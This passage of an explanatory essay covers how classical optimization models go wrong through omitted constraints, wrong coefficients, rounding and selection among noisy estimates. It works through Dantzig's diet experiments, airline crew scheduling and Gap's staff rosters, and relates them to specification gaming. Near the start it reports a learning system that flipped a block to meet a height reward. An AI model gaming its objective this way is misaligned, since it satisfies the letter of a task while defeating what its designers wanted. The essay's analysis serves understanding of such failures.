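# How classical optimizers exploited errors in their own models, and what this shows about specification gaming

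## What an optimizer is given and how its answer can be wrong

Mathematical optimization is the branch of applied mathematics that looks for the best decision that a set of conditions allows. Refineries use it to blend fuel, and investors use it to divide money among assets. Someone first writes a model to stand in for the real problem. The model consists of an objective, constraints and the numbers in both. An optimizer is a procedure that searches for the decision with the best objective value the model allows. Every model leaves things out, and most contain numbers that are somewhat off. The best decision in the model often depends on such an error.

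A related problem in AI is called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. In one of the paper's examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The learning system flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues trace such results to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. This makes older optimizers a useful comparison, since their models are often small enough to examine in detail.

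### A factory with two products

In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician advising the US Air Force, was trying to mechanize the planning of training and supply. He had equations for the supplies on hand and the outputs the plan had to deliver, but such a system normally has many solutions. *George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)*, by Cottle, Johnson and Wets, recounts that he singled out a "best" one by adding an objective function, a linear formula to make as large or as small as possible. This was new in planning circles. A problem with a linear objective and linear constraints is called a linear program, from an older sense of "program" meaning a plan.

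*What Is Optimization?*, a textbook chapter, has an example small enough to solve with a pencil. A company makes two television sets, the Astro and the Cosmo. One production line can turn out 60 Astros a day and another can turn out 50 Cosmos. An Astro takes one hour of labour and a Cosmo takes two, and the company has 120 hours of labour a day. Each Astro brings in $20 of profit and each Cosmo $30. Writing A and C for the daily output of each set, the model is:

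Maximize 20A + 30C

subject to A ≤ 60, C ≤ 50, A + 2C ≤ 120, A ≥ 0, C ≥ 0.

A and C are the decision variables, the quantities the company can choose. The formula 20A + 30C is the objective, and the inequalities are the constraints. The fixed numbers are the model's parameters, and those that multiply a variable, such as 20 and 30, are coefficients. A plan that satisfies every constraint is feasible.

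On a graph with A along one axis and C along the other, the feasible plans fill a five-sided region. Plans that earn the same profit lie on a straight line, and the lines for higher profits are parallel to it and farther from the origin. The best plan is the last point in the region that the line touches as it slides outward, which is where the Astro limit meets the labour limit. There A = 60, so 60 + 2C = 120 and C = 30, and the profit is 20 × 60 + 30 × 30 = $2,100. The Cosmo earns more per set but uses twice the labour, so the best plan leaves capacity for 20 Cosmos unused.

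Comparing the region's five corners gives the same answer. The last three columns show the total earnings at each corner if an Astro earns less than $20.

| Astros | Cosmos | Profit at $20 per Astro | At $16 | At $15 | At $14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 1,200 | 960 | 900 | 840 |
| 60 | 30 | 2,100 | 1,860 | 1,800 | 1,740 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,900 | 1,820 | 1,800 | 1,780 |
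| 0 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

### Why the answer lies at a corner

Comparing corners is enough for any linear program that has an optimum and whose feasible region has a corner. A corner is a feasible point that does not lie midway between two other feasible points. A short proof by So (2025), in *Elements of Linear Programming*, moves from any other feasible plan to a corner without lowering profit. Some straight line through the plan allows a small move in both directions while every binding limit stays binding. Because profit is linear, it either rises in one direction along this line or stays flat. The proof moves in the rising direction, or in either direction if profit is flat, until another limit binds. A rising move must meet a limit, because otherwise profit could grow forever and the problem would have no optimum. If a flat move meets no limit, the opposite direction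 must meet one, because a region with a corner cannot contain a whole infinite line. Each stop adds a binding limit, so with n variables, repeating the move leads to a corner after at most n stops. Every feasible plan therefore has a corner at least as good, and since there are finitely many corners, the best of them is an optimum.

In the factory, a walk might start at 30 Astros and 20 Cosmos, which earns $1,200. Raising A until the Astro line is full gives $1,800, and then raising C until the labour runs out gives $2,100. (The walk happens to end at the best corner here. The proof needs only that it ends at one no worse than the start.)

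The requirement that a corner exist is easy to meet. *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, from an MIT course, proves that a non-empty region has a corner exactly when it contains no infinite line. Any model whose quantities cannot go below zero meets this condition. Dantzig's simplex method also moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region. According to Cottle and colleagues, he set the method aside at first because he expected such an indirect path to be too slow.

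The theorem allows ties. At $15 per Astro, two corners of the factory's region earn $1,800, and so does every plan on the edge between them. *Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009), a study of metabolism, proves that for almost every choice of coefficients that gives a bounded optimum, the optimum is a single corner. But Gurobi's *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, part of the manual for a commercial solver (a program that carries out the search), warns that ties are common in practice because real coefficients are not arbitrary. For example, the cost of a staffing plan may depend on how many people work on a given day and not on which people. The simplex method returns a corner even when there is a tie.

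Plans at a corner are extreme because some quantities are at their limits, often zero, and those limits determine much of the plan. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, gives a model that finds the cheapest menu of corn, milk and bread with enough calories and vitamin A, and with at most ten servings of each food. The answer is ten servings of milk, ten of bread and 1.94 of corn, for $3.15. If the limits on milk and bread are raised to eleven, the cheapest menu has no corn and costs $2.99. The limit of ten determined most of the original menu, though whoever chose it probably meant it as a loose safeguard.

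A tiny change in a single coefficient can also produce a very different plan. At exactly $15 per Astro, the solver in *What Is Optimization?* reports 20 Astros and 50 Cosmos. At $15.0001 it reports 60 Astros and 30 Cosmos, while the total profit rises only from $1,800 to $1,800.006. In linear programs generally, the optimal value changes without jumps as a cost coefficient gradually changes, but the optimal plan can jump from one corner to another. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) works through a two-variable case in which (3, 1) is the only optimal plan until the parameter reaches a critical value, where (0, 0) becomes equally good. Energy modellers call the effect "penny switching", and *Cost Uncertainties in Energy System Optimisation Models* (2019) proposes a quadratic objective to avoid it.

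How much this matters depends on what the objective leaves out. Near the switching point the two plans are worth almost the same in the model, so picking the wrong one at $15.0001 costs the company less than half a cent. Istace and colleagues prove that the jumps disappear if one considers all plans within any small tolerance of the optimum instead of only the exact optimum, and they argue that exact optimality often has no practical meaning when the data are uncertain. But switching plans would require the company to move a large part of its workforce from one line to the other, and the model leaves out the cost of doing so. A larger error in the coefficient, of several dollars instead of a hundredth of a cent, loses money even by the model's own measure.

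### Four places where error enters

The model may leave something out. If the company's analyst forgets the labour constraint, the optimizer recommends 60 Astros and 50 Cosmos for a profit of $2,700, a plan that needs 160 hours of labour when the factory has 120. Nothing in the output looks odd. If the analyst had also forgotten the Cosmo limit, the solver would have reported that profit is unlimited, and the error would have been easier to catch. Omissions belong to a wider class of errors called misspecification, in which the form of the model is wrong. *Introduction to Linear Programming*, another textbook chapter, gives the example of a product with a start-up cost. The product's profit is not proportional to output, so a model that multiplies output by a constant will be wrong however carefully someone measures the constant.

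A model can have the right form but contain a wrong number. Suppose an accountant works from one month of sales and estimates the profit on an Astro at $16 when it is really $14. The company then builds 60 Astros a day when 20 would have earned more. An error that comes from limited or noisy data is usually called estimation error. Linear programming treats every parameter as a known constant. *Introduction to Linear Programming* says that real applications seldom satisfy this assumption precisely, because most plans concern the future and rest on forecasts.

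The calculation may be inaccurate. If a program rounded labour to the nearest hour, a set needing 1.4 hours would count as needing one, and the optimizer would fill the schedule with such sets. Real solvers also round, though far more finely. A computer stores 0.1 with an error of about 10⁻¹⁷, and Gurobi by default treats a solution as optimal if it passes the test for optimality to within 10⁻⁶. These inaccuracies are usually harmless. But suppose the feasible region is one unit tall and a million units wide, and the objective is height minus 0.0000005 times width. The best corner is at width zero and has a value of 1. Because that coefficient is smaller than the tolerance, the solver may instead report the corner a million units away, whose value is 0.5.

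The last source of error is selection among noisy estimates, which can mislead even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Suppose the company surveys a few customers about each of forty new designs, all of which would actually earn the same, and builds the one with the highest forecast. That design will almost certainly earn less than its forecast, because the highest forecast comes from a survey that happened to come out well. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

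### Estimated value, realized value and the word "exploits"

All four errors create a gap between the estimated value f̂(x) of a plan x, which is what the plan is worth according to the model, and its realized value f(x), which is what it turns out to be worth. If x̂ is the plan with the highest estimated value among those the model allows, the gap is f̂(x̂) − f(x̂).

In the accountant's case, the chosen plan of 60 Astros and 30 Cosmos has an estimated value of $1,860 and a realized value of $1,740, a gap of $120. The best plan at the true profit of $14 per Astro would have earned $1,780, so the error cost the company $40. A plan can fall short of its estimated value and still be the best choice. If the estimated profit had been $20 and the true profit $16, the gap would have been $240 but the loss zero, because the same plan is best at either figure.

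When the model lacks a constraint, the realized value depends on what people do once they find the plan can't be completed. Without the labour limit, the estimate was $2,700, but the factory will earn $1,900 if it makes the Cosmos first and runs out of labour hours partway through the Astros, or $2,100 if it makes the Astros first.

The estimated value of any plan equals its realized value plus the model's error about that plan, so a search for the highest estimate favours plans for which either part is large. Among plans of similar real worth, the winner will tend to be the one whose value the model overestimates most. An optimizer "exploits" the errors in its model only in this sense. The simplex method, for example, compares numbers and moves along edges. It has no aims and no access to the true values, so it cannot tell an error from a fact.

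The factory shows the effect with one uncertain number. Suppose the true profit on an Astro is $15, so that both leading corners earn $1,800, and the estimate is equally likely to be $14 or $16. At $16 the optimizer chooses 60 Astros, for an estimated value of $1,860. At $14 it chooses 20, for an estimated value of $1,780. These values average $1,820, which is $20 too high, even though the estimate of the Astro's profit was right on average. The optimizer chose more Astros when the estimate was too high, so the upward error was multiplied by 60 and the downward error by only 20. An error that makes a good plan look bad can do just as much harm, but people rarely notice it because nobody carries out the plan.

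This tendency has one practical use, which is that it makes optimizers good at exposing mistakes in a model. *Introduction to Linear Programming* points out that a nonsensical optimal solution is a sign that someone formulated the model incorrectly. This helps only when a person can recognize the nonsense, and a solution of 60 Astros and 50 Cosmos looks sensible to anyone who does not know the size of the workforce.

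Someone who has not yet acted on an optimizer's plan can therefore check it in a definite order. The first step is to look for anything the model omits, because more data cannot repair an omission. The classic case is Dantzig's attempt to compute a diet for himself, which prescribed absurd quantities of vinegar, and work schedules provide more serious ones. The second step is to check the calculation, and the third is to check whether the plan still works if the data are slightly wrong. The fourth is to correct the plan's estimated value for selection, which matters most in investment portfolios, where the numbers are many and noisy. The last is to measure what the plan delivers, as researchers have tried to do for the placement of refugees. The next question is which of these checks carry over to AI systems, whose objectives are often learned scores that no one wrote down line by line.

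## Finding what the model leaves out: Dantzig's diet

Dantzig's diet grew out of a problem that the economist George Stigler took up in 1945, which was to find the cheapest year's food that would keep a man healthy. Stigler had prices for 77 foods and minimum amounts of nine nutrients, including calories. No one yet had a general method for such problems, so he shortened the list by hand. He dropped any food that a mixture of others could beat on every nutrient for the same money, then compared some of the remaining combinations. He arrived at wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, for $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators tried out the simplex method on the same data. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, they needed about 120 man-days and found an optimum of $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's diet.

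The menu is short because it is at a corner of the set of allowed diets. There are 77 food quantities to choose, so at least 77 limits must be met exactly at a corner. At most nine of these can be nutrient minimums, and the rest hold foods at zero, so the menu contains at most nine foods.

Stigler knew his model was incomplete, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Professional dieticians' cheapest diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. Stigler left these out to separate the cost of physical needs from the cost of everything else. His list of physical needs was also incomplete, since he noted that the body requires about thirteen minerals and an uncertain number of vitamins. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) reports that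 when researchers solved the problem again with 1998 data, the men's diet fell short of the minimum for carbohydrates, which are not among Stigler's nine nutrients.

### What the computer prescribed

In the early 1950s Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a linear program choose his meals and to eat whatever it prescribed. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalled that he had no interest in saving money this time. His complaint about diets was that "one's always hungry", so he wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. As a measure of fullness he took the weight of a food minus the weight of its water. If dᵢ is the dry weight of a kilogram of food i, cᵢ its calories and xᵢ the number of kilograms eaten, the core of the model is:

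Maximize d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + dₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ 1,500, and every xᵢ ≥ 0,

together with the usual nutritional requirements. Dantzig had data for more than 500 foods punched onto cards for RAND's IBM 701 computer.

The first menu was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of it counted towards fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. He stirred four into a cup of hot water, tried it and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig then limited himself to three cubes a day.

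The third menu contained two pounds of bran. Dantzig's wife, Anne, doubted that he would even make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. With that limit in the model, the fourth menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. Anne then put him on her own diet, which borrowed some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

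The details of the story are uncertain. In a later interview by Lustig, in *George Dantzig*, Dantzig spoke of "a couple of gallons" of vinegar, five bouillon cubes in the cup and a limit of two. The textbook chapter *Optimized Diet* says only that the story might be true. The smaller figure for vinegar is easier to believe, because vinegar has roughly 200 calories per kilogram, so 1,500 calories is 7.5 kg, or about two gallons. The 500 gallons in his earlier account would weigh nearly two tonnes and would fit under the calorie limit only if the data gave vinegar less than one calorie per kilogram. Both of Dantzig's versions include the vinegar, the 200 cubes and the same kinds of repair.

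### Why each food appeared

Vinegar ended up in the diet because of a false number. A version with three foods and only the calorie limit shows how much one such error can change the menu. With a single limit, the best menu takes all its calories from the food with the most dry weight per calorie.

| Food | Dry weight (g per kg) | Calories per kg | Dry weight per calorie (g) | Amount for 1,500 calories (kg) | Total dry weight (g) |
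|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 650 | 2,500 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 390 |
| Carrots | 120 | 400 | 0.30 | 3.75 | 450 |
| Vinegar, with the false figure | 1,000 | 200 | 5.00 | 7.5 | 7,500 |
| Vinegar, with a correct figure | 50 | 200 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 375 |

With the false figure, the answer is 7.5 kg of vinegar. Correcting it changes the answer to 3.75 kg of carrots, which is still not a workable diet, so the model needs a limit on carrots even though all its data are now right. If the dieter allows 1 kg of carrots, the remaining 1,100 calories go to 440 g of bread. If the dieter also limits bread to 300 g, the last 350 calories go to 1.75 kg of vinegar, because the model still has no limit on vinegar. Dantzig's decision to strike vinegar off the list therefore ruled out an answer that correcting the figure would not have, but it left in place any other liquid that the data source had listed as dry.

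The bouillon cubes showed that the model lacked a limit on salt. The nutritional requirements listed only minimums because, as the doctor explained, they were written for people who already knew not to eat too much salt. Dantzig claimed that his limit on the cubes was how upper bounds on variables first came into linear programming. The limit worked, but it applied only to the cubes, so another salty food could have replaced them. A limit on total sodium would have covered every salty food.

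The model also didn't limit bran to the amount a person can digest. The molasses appeared because Dantzig limited only the bran. He thought the two foods had similar nutritional content, so a menu with either one was worth almost the same in the model.

Such near-ties are easy to find. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Smith, 1961) looked for the diet with the fewest calories that met eight nutrient minimums. The best diet had 349.06 calories a day and consisted of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, turnip tops and wheat germ. The second best had 349.28 calories, with cabbage instead of wheat germ and 66 lettuce leaves. Forbidding wheat germ would have changed the menu but added only about a fifth of a calorie. When limiting one food only brings in a substitute, it is better to limit the combined amount of both, though a third food may still replace them.

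Dantzig's repairs never changed the objective, which was probably the weakest part of the model. A gram of salt adds as much to dry weight as a gram of protein. This helps to explain why the diet included bouillon cubes, which are largely salt, since salt contains no water or calories. In *The Stigler diet*, Collins describes a hypothesis that people feel full only when about 14% of their diet is protein. Stigler's menu has less than 10%, and Collins concludes that it would leave someone permanently hungry. If the hypothesis is right, a good measure of fullness would have to depend on what the dry weight consists of.

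Ignoring water is also questionable. In the table, 3.75 kg of carrots scores only slightly higher than 600 g of bread, though few people could finish the carrots. Because the objective is linear, the two-hundredth bouillon cube adds as much to the fullness score as the first. A modeller could reduce this problem by splitting each food into two variables, one earning full credit up to, say, 200 g and another earning less credit beyond that. Menus would then be more varied without a hard limit on every food.

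### Solving, reading and repairing

Other modelers can use Dantzig's routine. They solve the model and read the largest quantities first, in units a person can picture, such as cups per day. For each one, they find out which numbers make it attractive. If a number is false, they correct it and search the data for similar errors. If the numbers are right, the model probably lacks a limit that everyone took for granted, and they should add it, preferably as a limit on whatever does the harm. Then they solve the model again, because removing one extreme answer often brings up another. The routine may not carry over to trained systems, partly because it depends on a plan that a person can read line by line.

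The second step matters because an attractive number can be correct and still misleading. In *Optimized Diet*, a restaurant must add vitamins and fibre to its dishes as cheaply as possible. The optimal side dish contains 290 g of pickled cucumber, 38 g of cabbage and 9.5 g of carrot. The cucumber is there because it costs only €0.15 per kilogram, the accounting value of old stock in the cellar that the owner probably can't sell. That price is reasonable, so the fix is to limit the amount of cucumber in each dish.

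Repairs to a model can be wrong too. Fourer, Gay and Kernighan (2003), in *Diet and Other Input Models*, look for the cheapest week of packaged dinners that supplies at least the required amounts of four vitamins. The first answer is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese for $88.20. They point out that requiring exactly those amounts changes the menu to a mixture of chicken, macaroni and meat loaf for $89.99. The new constraints make the menu look better but have no basis in nutrition, since nothing is wrong with getting somewhat more vitamin C than the minimum.

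Their main repair is more sensible. It requires between two and ten packages of each dinner, sets a range for calories, and limits sodium to 40,000 mg a week. No menu meets all these conditions. The solver's last attempt has too little vitamin B2 and has reached the sodium limit, so Fourer and colleagues could relax either requirement. They raise the sodium limit to 50,000 mg, and the solver finds a menu for $118.06. But 50,000 mg a week is about three times what US guidelines now advise, and only someone who knows about nutrition can judge which requirement to relax. The repaired menu costs a third more than the first one, but most of that difference was never a real saving, because nobody would have eaten the macaroni.

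There is no formal rule for when to stop repairing the model. It is reasonable to stop when the people who must carry out the plan would accept it and any changes they still want would barely worsen its score on the model's objective. If every repair produces a new absurdity, as happened to Dantzig, the objective itself needs to be reexamined. It can also make sense to stop optimizing and use the output as a list of suggestions, as Anne did.

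### What dual prices reveal

Solvers also report a dual value for each constraint, which helps with this work. It is the rate at which the best objective value improves as the constraint is loosened. In Smith's problem, a nutrient's dual value is the number of calories the diet would save if the body needed one unit less of it. Smith's menu supplies over 23,500 units of vitamin A when the minimum is 5,000, so vitamin A's dual value is zero and a modest error in that minimum would not change the menu. Calcium is exactly at its minimum of 750 mg. If its dual value were high, the calcium figures would be among the first to check.

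In the three-food example, the false figure for vinegar gives the calorie limit a dual value of 5, meaning that one more calorie would add 5 g of dry food to the diet. A gram of sugar contains about four calories, so a calorie of sugar provides only a quarter of a gram. The dual value is twenty times that, which suggests an error in the data even to someone who has not looked at the menu.

Dual prices on the bounds help to tell a false number from a near-tie. If the modeller keeps the false figure but limits vinegar to 1 kg, the dual price of that limit is 940. Another kilogram of vinegar would add 1,000 g of supposed dry weight but use up the calories for half a kilogram of carrots, which would have provided 60 g. With correct data and a limit of 1 kg on carrots, the dual price is only 16, because bread is almost as good. A small dual price means that the bound barely lowers the total dry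 weight and is probably harmless. A very large one means that relaxing the bound would raise the total greatly, and the modeller should find out why before moving on. However, dual prices exist only for constraints that are in the model, so the salt limit that no one had written down had none.

### Errors that look reasonable

Dantzig's method misses errors that produce plausible results, such as the missing labour limit in the factory plan. Suppose the vinegar figure is correct but the data give bread 800 g of dry weight per kilogram instead of 650. Bread then has 0.32 g per calorie and beats carrots, so the optimal menu is 600 g of bread. Most readers would find this more sensible than 3.75 kg of carrots, but it actually provides 390 g of dry weight, while the carrots would have provided 450 g. Dantzig also had the unusual advantage of having to eat the result. His colleague Ray Fulkerson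 objected that people solve models to get plans for others to follow, not for themselves. A work schedule can look orderly to a planner while leaving out the burdens it places on staff.

The problem has become more common now that large language models write optimization models from plain-language descriptions. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), sending a solver's error messages back to the language model addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. In the other cases, the code runs without warning but solves the wrong problem. On tasks that combined several requirements, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a model with a feasible solution 91.1% of the time but a correct model only 0.5% of the time.

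Comparing the answer with a known optimal value can also miss errors. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had experts label 6,292 optimization models written by thirteen language models. Even when the optimal value was right, the model or its code contained an error in up to 31.1% of cases, depending on the language model. For example, leaving out a constraint that does not bind has no effect on the value until the data change. The experts found 1,126 models with errors in the variables, such as allowing fractions of something that comes in whole units. They also found 675 with errors in the code, 571 in the constraints and only 92 in the objective.

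Constraints are more prominent among the errors that are hardest to remove. *SemOPT* (2026) examines 40 wrong answers that remained after an automatic correction procedure. Of these, 28 came from faults in the mathematical model, 15 of them in constraints. The paper explains that constraints carry the requirements a description leaves implicit, much as Dantzig's nutritional requirements left out salt. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) gives an example in which a language model omitted the rule that whatever flows into a point of a network must flow out again. When the language model was first asked to identify the type of problem, it recognized a maximum-flow problem and included the rule. This works for textbook problems, whose standard constraints are familiar, but it would not help with a requirement specific to one factory.

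Reviewing the code again may miss an error that is also in the mathematical model. In an example from *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026), the problem requires 5B ≥ 2A, but both the model and the code have 5B ≤ 2A, so comparing the two does not reveal the error.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test a model by changing its data and checking how the answer responds. For example, raising a budget should never make the best plan worse. If cutting a capacity to zero should make the task impossible but the solver still finds a plan, the constraint is probably missing. Their tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models and caught 56.1% of the planted errors of the main kinds. An older test, which raises an alarm whenever the objective changes too little, flagged 54.9% of the correct models. Li and Hai also prove that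 their tests cannot detect extra constraints that never bind in any test, or a single number on the wrong scale unless the tests can swap it with the number for an interchangeable item.

Dantzig's first model would probably have passed testing, because it used the false water content as intended and no test would have checked for a salt limit that wasn't in the description.

Another approach starts from people's corrections, as Dantzig's repairs did. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this is difficult with a factory that makes x motors and y machines, where each machine needs a motor. The model maximizes 2x + 5y subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4, in whole numbers, but omits the rule x ≥ y. Its answer is three machines and no motors. A user changes this to two of each, which is the best plan under the missing rule. But a limit of two machines would also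 make the user's plan optimal, and so would raising the value of a motor from 2 to 4. The right repair can't be identified from the correction alone, and the wrong ones will fail when capacities change, a weakness shared by Dantzig's limit of three bouillon cubes.

Their system has a language model propose repairs that make sense in context, then uses optimization to fit the numbers and test the result against past corrections. With 128 examples for each of 38 faulty models, it recovered the intended behaviour in at least one of five runs for 78.9% of the models, compared with 60.5% for the same language model alone. The average success rates for a single run were lower, at 64.2% and 46.8%. These are good results for errors that users notice and correct, but the method cannot learn from a faulty plan that looks reasonable and that the user accepts.

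## Checking schedules for costs the model omits

A roster that gives every airline crew just enough time to reach its next flight looks efficient, so its faults are harder to spot than those of a diet that includes 500 gallons of vinegar. An hour between two flights costs the airline money because the crew is on duty without flying, but it also keeps a late arrival from delaying the next departure. If no flight in the model is ever late, the hour adds cost and no benefit, and an optimizer will cut it whenever the rules on rest and connection times allow.

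### Airline crews and late flights

Crew planners work with pairings, which are sequences of flights that one crew can legally fly before returning to its home base. If cₚ is the planned cost of pairing p, and xₚ is 1 when the airline uses that pairing and 0 when it does not, the basic model is:

Minimize the sum of cₚxₚ over all pairings

subject to exactly one chosen pairing covering each flight.

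Spare time raises cₚ through pay and hotel bills, and the formula has no term for its benefits. Rosenberger, Schaefer and colleagues (2002) point out in *A Stochastic Model of Airline Operations* that traditional planning models evaluate plans as if every flight ran on schedule, which rarely happens.

Short connections spread delays most when the crew also changes planes. Suppose a crew lands 40 minutes late and is due to fly out on another plane, which is ready to go. That plane has to wait for the crew, and the plane they came in on will probably leave late too, with a different crew. One late arrival can therefore delay two departures, and each of those can delay others. If the crew had stayed with its plane, only one departure would have been late. For this reason, Weide, Ryan and Ehrgott (2010) penalize changes of plane when the time on the ground is short.

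A small example shows how the omission can reverse the ranking of two plans. Each plan has one risky connection. The tight plan costs 100, and the crew misses the connection 20% of the time. The looser plan costs 104, and the crew misses it 4% of the time. Each miss costs the airline 40. The expected costs are:

Tight plan: 100 + 0.20 × 40 = 108

Looser plan: 104 + 0.04 × 40 = 105.6

The tight plan is cheaper by 4 in the basic model, but the looser plan is actually cheaper by 2.4 once misses are counted. The looser plan adds 4 to the basic cost and avoids 0.16 misses on average, so it is better whenever a miss costs more than 25. The airline can check this without a precise figure for the cost of a miss.

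### Three ways to account for delay

One remedy is to include the cost of delays in the model, as Yen and Birge do in *A stochastic programming approach to the airline crew scheduling problem* (2006). In their model, the airline first chooses its pairings, then delays occur and add costs. The optimizer minimizes the planned cost plus the average cost of the delays. Their model is much harder to solve than the basic one because one late crew can hold up another, so the cost of delay depends on the whole schedule.

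In *Airline Crew Scheduling Under Uncertainty* (2005), Schaefer, Johnson and colleagues looked for approximations of the scheduling problem that a computer could still solve. They built schedules for three fleets, which performed better than schedules from the standard method in a model of operations with disruptions. They also calculated, under mild assumptions, a lower bound on what any schedule would cost in operation, and some of their schedules came very close to it.

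Another remedy is to treat reliability as a second objective, as Ehrgott and Ryan (2002) do in *Constructing robust crew schedules with bicriteria optimization*. They looked for Pareto optimal schedules, meaning those where the airline cannot improve cost or reliability without making the other worse. Using real data from an airline's domestic network, they found that a small increase in cost bought a considerable gain in reliability. Most of the extra money went on overnight stays, which allowed crews to change planes less often. (Airline researchers call such schedules "robust", but robust optimization, which protects a plan against a stated range of errors in the data, is a separate technique.)

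Schaefer and colleagues measured performance in simulated operations, and Ehrgott and Ryan compared planned schedules, so neither result comes from real airline flights. Both support the claim that a little slack is worth its cost, but the size of the benefit in practice depends on how well their models represent delays.

*A comparison of stochastic programming and bi-objective optimisation approaches* compares Yen and Birge's method with Ehrgott and Ryan's. Adding two more plans to the example shows how the methods' answers can differ.

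| Plan | Planned cost | Chance of a miss | Expected cost if a miss costs 20 | If it costs 40 | If it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 100 | 20% | 104 | 108 | 140 |
| Fairly tight | 103 | 10% | 105 | 107 | 123 |
| Looser | 104 | 4% | 104.8 | 105.6 | 112 |
| Loosest | 110 | 0% | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Pricing delay produces a single plan, which depends on the price chosen. With a second objective, planners would see all four plans and choose among them. They would still have to judge what a miss costs, since the looser plan makes sense on expected cost only if a miss costs between 25 and 150. But they would also see the fairly tight plan, which never has the lowest expected cost, whatever a miss costs, even though no other plan beats it on both cost and reliability. A planner with a budget of 103 would want to consider it.

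Planners can also test a finished schedule by simulating many days of random delays. A simulation can include details that would make an optimization model too hard to solve, such as how controllers reassign crews after a disruption. But it cannot repair the schedule, and if the optimizer has produced only tight plans, planners will learn only that they are all expensive. The simulator is also a model, and it may make a bad plan look safe if it treats delays as independent when a storm would hold up every flight at an airport.

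Simulation therefore seems a sensible final test, whichever method produced the schedule. Pricing suits an airline with good records of what delays cost, and a second objective suits an airline without them.

### Staff schedules at Gap

Shops use similar software to plan working hours. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, explain how a retailer typically does this. The finance department forecasts a week's sales from the same week a year earlier, adjusting for business trends and the weather. An algorithm turns the forecast into hours of labour, and the software divides those hours among staff according to when they are available. At the clothing chain Gap, the resulting schedules changed from day to day and week to week.

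The software accounted for labour hours but not for the problems caused by unstable schedules. Managers told the researchers that irregular shifts made employees late and left them less familiar with the stock. Revising the schedules also took time. One manager of a medium-sized store spent three to four hours on each schedule before the researchers helped make shifts more regular, and an hour and a half afterwards.

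Such costs are hard to find in a company's own data. If unstable hours reduce sales this year, the company bases next year's staffing on the lower figure. The forecast can then be accurate even though a better schedule would have led to more sales. The people who worked the schedules also had little influence over the software. Some staff at headquarters dismissed managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors had encouraged.

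The researchers tested more stable schedules in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores made the changes and nine served as controls. The researchers assigned 25 at random, and the other three, which had taken part in a pretest, stayed in the treatment group. Managers in the treatment stores tried to standardize shift start and end times and give people the same shifts each week. They offered a core group a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week, and staff could swap shifts through an app. Thirteen of the stores also received extra staff when the researchers thought they were short-handed. Gap's software continued to generate schedules, but managers in these stores overrode part or all of them more often than not.

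Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, report that sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. They compared stores by the group they were assigned to, whether or not managers carried out all the changes. (The 2018 report had given an increase of 7%, but for median sales.) Equitable Growth, which helped to fund the trial, also cites an estimate of 16.4% in *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*, adjusted for how fully stores adopted the changes. The 5.1% figure is safer, because adjustments of this kind generally need the further assumption that being in the treatment group helped only through the changes managers adopted.

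Unlike the airline results, these come from real operations. They are good evidence that the software's schedules left out something worth money to Gap itself. They don't show how much of the gain came from more stable schedules, because the stores made several changes at once. The extra staff probably explain only part of the gain, since they cost about $31,200 and the estimated additional revenue was $2.9 million. Before the main trial began, Gap had already ended on-call shifts and given two weeks' notice of schedules at every store, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of either policy.

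The software caused only part of the instability. Williams and colleagues found that changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed promotions and deliveries at short notice. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another got four days' notice of a visit by executives and had to add 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare.

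A modeller could still include the omitted cost by adding a penalty of λ|hᵢₜ − hᵢ,ₜ₋₁| to the objective for each person and week, where hᵢₜ is the number of hours person i works in week t and λ is the cost of changing someone's weekly hours by one hour. The trial suggests that λ should be greater than zero, but doesn't establish its value. The penalty would also be zero if someone's shifts moved from Monday mornings to Saturday nights and their total hours stayed the same, so the model would need another term for the timing of shifts.

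### When people dispute the objective

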